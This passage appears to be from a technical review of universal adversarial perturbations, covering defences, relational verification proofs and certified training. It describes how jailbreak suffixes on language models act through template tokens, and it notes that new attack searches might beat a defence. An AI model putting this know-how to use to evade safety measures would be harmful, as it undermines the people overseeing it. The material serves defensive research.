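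Democratic Training repairs a network by changing ordinary images so that they produce low entropy, then training the network to classify them correctly. It does not need to compute a universal perturbation. Across seven networks, the average success rate of perturbations aimed at a chosen label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on unmodified images fell by about two percentage points, and the repair used at most 5% of the training data.

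The 2.8% includes only images that received the attacker's chosen label. After the repair, average accuracy under attack was 69.3%, compared with about 80% on unmodified images, so the perturbations still caused many other errors. The gap was much larger on VGG-19, where accuracy was 43% under attack and about 66% on unmodified images.

The repair's success is also weaker evidence for the entropy theory than it seems. Democratic Training fits a separate change to each image, so it resembles training on fitted attacks. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, training on fitted attacks gave considerable protection against universal perturbations. Training on fitted changes of the same size that don't change entropy would show whether lowering entropy matters.

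### Weakening a suffix's influence

Ben-Tov and colleagues based a defence on their finding that suffixes act through the template tokens just before the response. While the model processes a prompt, the defence takes the 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to those tokens with the highest attention scores and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. It doesn't require retraining the model or identifying which part of the prompt is the suffix.

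They tested it on a fixed set of 1,500 suffix attacks for each model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MMLU (points) | Change in AlpacaEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 60% | 9% | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 16% | −0.7 | −1.0 |
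| Llama 3.1 | 60% | 24% | −0.6 | −1.6 |

The researchers chose the attacks so that 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline, so the initial 60% does not estimate how vulnerable the models are. The defence stopped at least 84% of the successful attacks on Gemma2, 73% on Qwen2.5 and 60% on Llama 3.1. Because the attacks combined many suffixes with many requests, this result supports the view that they depend on a common route through the model.

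However, the reported attacks all came from searches on the undefended models, so a new search might still find suffixes that work despite the defence. In the VGG-F experiment, the retrained network was still highly vulnerable to a new perturbation. If new searches on the defended models also failed, that would be good reason to think the defence had removed the shared weakness. If they succeeded, the original suffixes would still have shared a route, but the models would have others.

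Even for the old suffixes, part of the drop may come from disturbing the model rather than from weakening the right contributions. Weakening a random 1% of the contributions would measure this. If that stopped 10% of the successful attacks on Gemma2, the other 74 percentage points would be due to the choice of contributions.

### Proving that no shared attack exists

Certification tries to prove that no attack exists, which a failed search can't do, by calculating limits on a network's output under every input change of a given size.

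*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) distinguishes between a network that can be fooled on every input, possibly by a different change each time, and one that can be fooled on most inputs by the same change.

A shared attack can never do more damage than the best attacks fitted to each input, so resisting shared attacks is an easier standard to meet. Suppose an attack is a single number d between −1 and 1. Input A fails when d is above 0.5, and input B fails when d is below −0.5. Each input fails for some value of d, so the share of inputs that resist every allowed attack is 0%. But no single value of d defeats both, so accuracy under the worst shared attack is 50%.

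The proof is harder because a verifier has to consider several inputs at once. Banerjee and Singh (2024) point out in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that checking inputs separately cannot rule out a common attack when each input can be attacked individually.

Their method turns conflict between inputs into a proof. Let mᵢ(d) be the margin by which the network classifies input i correctly under the change d, so that a negative margin means an error. The verifier first finds a linear lower bound,

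mᵢ(d) ≥ aᵢ + Lᵢ · d,

that holds for every allowed d. It then averages these bounds with weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. If no entry of d can exceed ε in size, the average margin is at least

Σ wᵢaᵢ − ε ‖Σ wᵢLᵢ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If this number is zero or more, at least one input keeps a margin of zero or more under every allowed change, so no single change defeats them all. The subtracted term is small when the slopes Lᵢ cancel. Looking for weights that make them cancel resembles MGDA's search for the shortest weighted average of the gradients.

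The earlier example with the curved boundary shows how this differs from comparing gradients. The two inputs' gradients were exactly opposed at the start, yet one attack succeeded on both inputs. Under an attack (s, h), the margin is 1 − h − 0.04s² for input A and 1 + h − 0.04s² for input B.

If neither coordinate can exceed 4 in size, 0.04s² is at most 0.64, so the margins are at least 0.36 − h and 0.36 + h. Averaging the two bounds cancels h and leaves 0.36, which proves that no allowed attack defeats both inputs. If the limit is 5.1, the same calculation gives about −0.04 and the proof fails, as it should. The gradients at the start are the same in both cases, but the bounds cover every change the attacker could make within the limit. Conflict between the slopes of the bounds can therefore prove that two inputs share no failure within that limit.

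### What the proofs achieve

The bounds also have to be tight, because a loose bound can fail to prove something true. Banerjee and Singh choose the bounds for several inputs that work best in combination. For sets of ten CIFAR-10 images, this raised the accuracy they could prove under a shared perturbation by up to 22 percentage points over the previous best method. In *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Xu and Singh instead track the differences between the network's computations on different inputs.

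*Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) presents a later verifier that also splits a hard problem into easier cases, for example by whether a particular neuron is active. The experiments used sets of 50 images that the network classified correctly without an attack, with a limit of 50 minutes per set. For one small CIFAR-10 network, the verifier proved an average accuracy of at least 59.8% under the worst shared perturbation, compared with 53.6% for the best method that checks each image separately. On average, therefore, no single perturbation of the allowed size can make this network misclassify more than about 40% of the images in a set.

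Both percentages are lower limits on the true values, and the 6.2-point difference between them depends on how tight each method's bounds are, so it does not measure how many images have only local weaknesses. The proofs also cover only the sampled images, so a claim about the whole distribution still needs a statistical argument.

Neither verifier works on networks trained on data as large as ImageNet, and the language models in the suffix experiments are much larger than the networks they have verified. In August 2026, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues still called this kind of verification "much underexplored" in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Their verifier splits cases according to the difference between two runs of the network. It performed better than earlier approaches on 817 problems, but it is designed to prove that similar inputs produce similar outputs,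 not that a network resists universal perturbations.

### Training for a proof

A developer can also train a network to make such a proof easier. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) fit a perturbation to each image in a batch, then train the network to classify every image correctly under the perturbations fitted to the other images. They leave out the image's own perturbation because a perturbation that fools only one image doesn't work as a shared attack. To support a proof, the training covers a small region around each perturbed image.

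On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 8, the resulting network had an accuracy of 63.1% on unmodified images, compared with 52.8% for the most accurate of the earlier certified methods, which protect each image separately. Its provable accuracy under a shared perturbation was 39.9%, slightly below the 41.6% of the best earlier method. When Xu and Singh added each image's own perturbation back into the training to protect against local weaknesses as well, accuracy on unmodified images fell to 50.2%, while provable accuracy under a shared perturbation rose by only 0.2 points.

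The network from universal adversarial training had a provable accuracy of only 0.87%, even though Shafahi and colleagues had found accuracies above 90% when they attacked such networks. The two results are compatible because Xu and Singh calculated the worst case for five images at a time. Each group of five could have a different perturbation, and fooling five images is easier than fooling thousands. The bounds are also loose for networks that were not trained to make such proofs easier. The true accuracy under one perturbation shared by all the test images could lie anywhere between these two figures.

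### Repairing one group and attacking another

A successful repair doesn't prove that the failures had a common cause. Universal adversarial training might fix several separate flaws at once, just as one attack might combine several tricks. Training on attacks fitted to individual images also protects against shared attacks. A narrow repair, such as weakening 1% of the attention contributions, gives better evidence about the cause, but only if it also holds up against a new search for attacks.

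None of these experiments repaired a model on one group of inputs and then built new attacks on another, which would test for a common cause more directly. Suppose new attacks succeed on 60% of held-out requests in both group A and group B, and a developer then repairs the model using only group A. The table shows two invented outcomes:

| Success of newly built attacks | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
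| Before the repair | 60% | 60% |
| After, if the groups have a common flaw | 10% | 15% |
| After, if their flaws are separate | 10% | 55% |

The searches need the same controls as those for a transfer matrix, and the tester has to build separate attacks for each group. Retraining a second copy of the model on ordinary data for the same length of time would show how much of the change comes from retraining alone. The tester should also check that the repaired model still answers harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would also produce low numbers in both groups.
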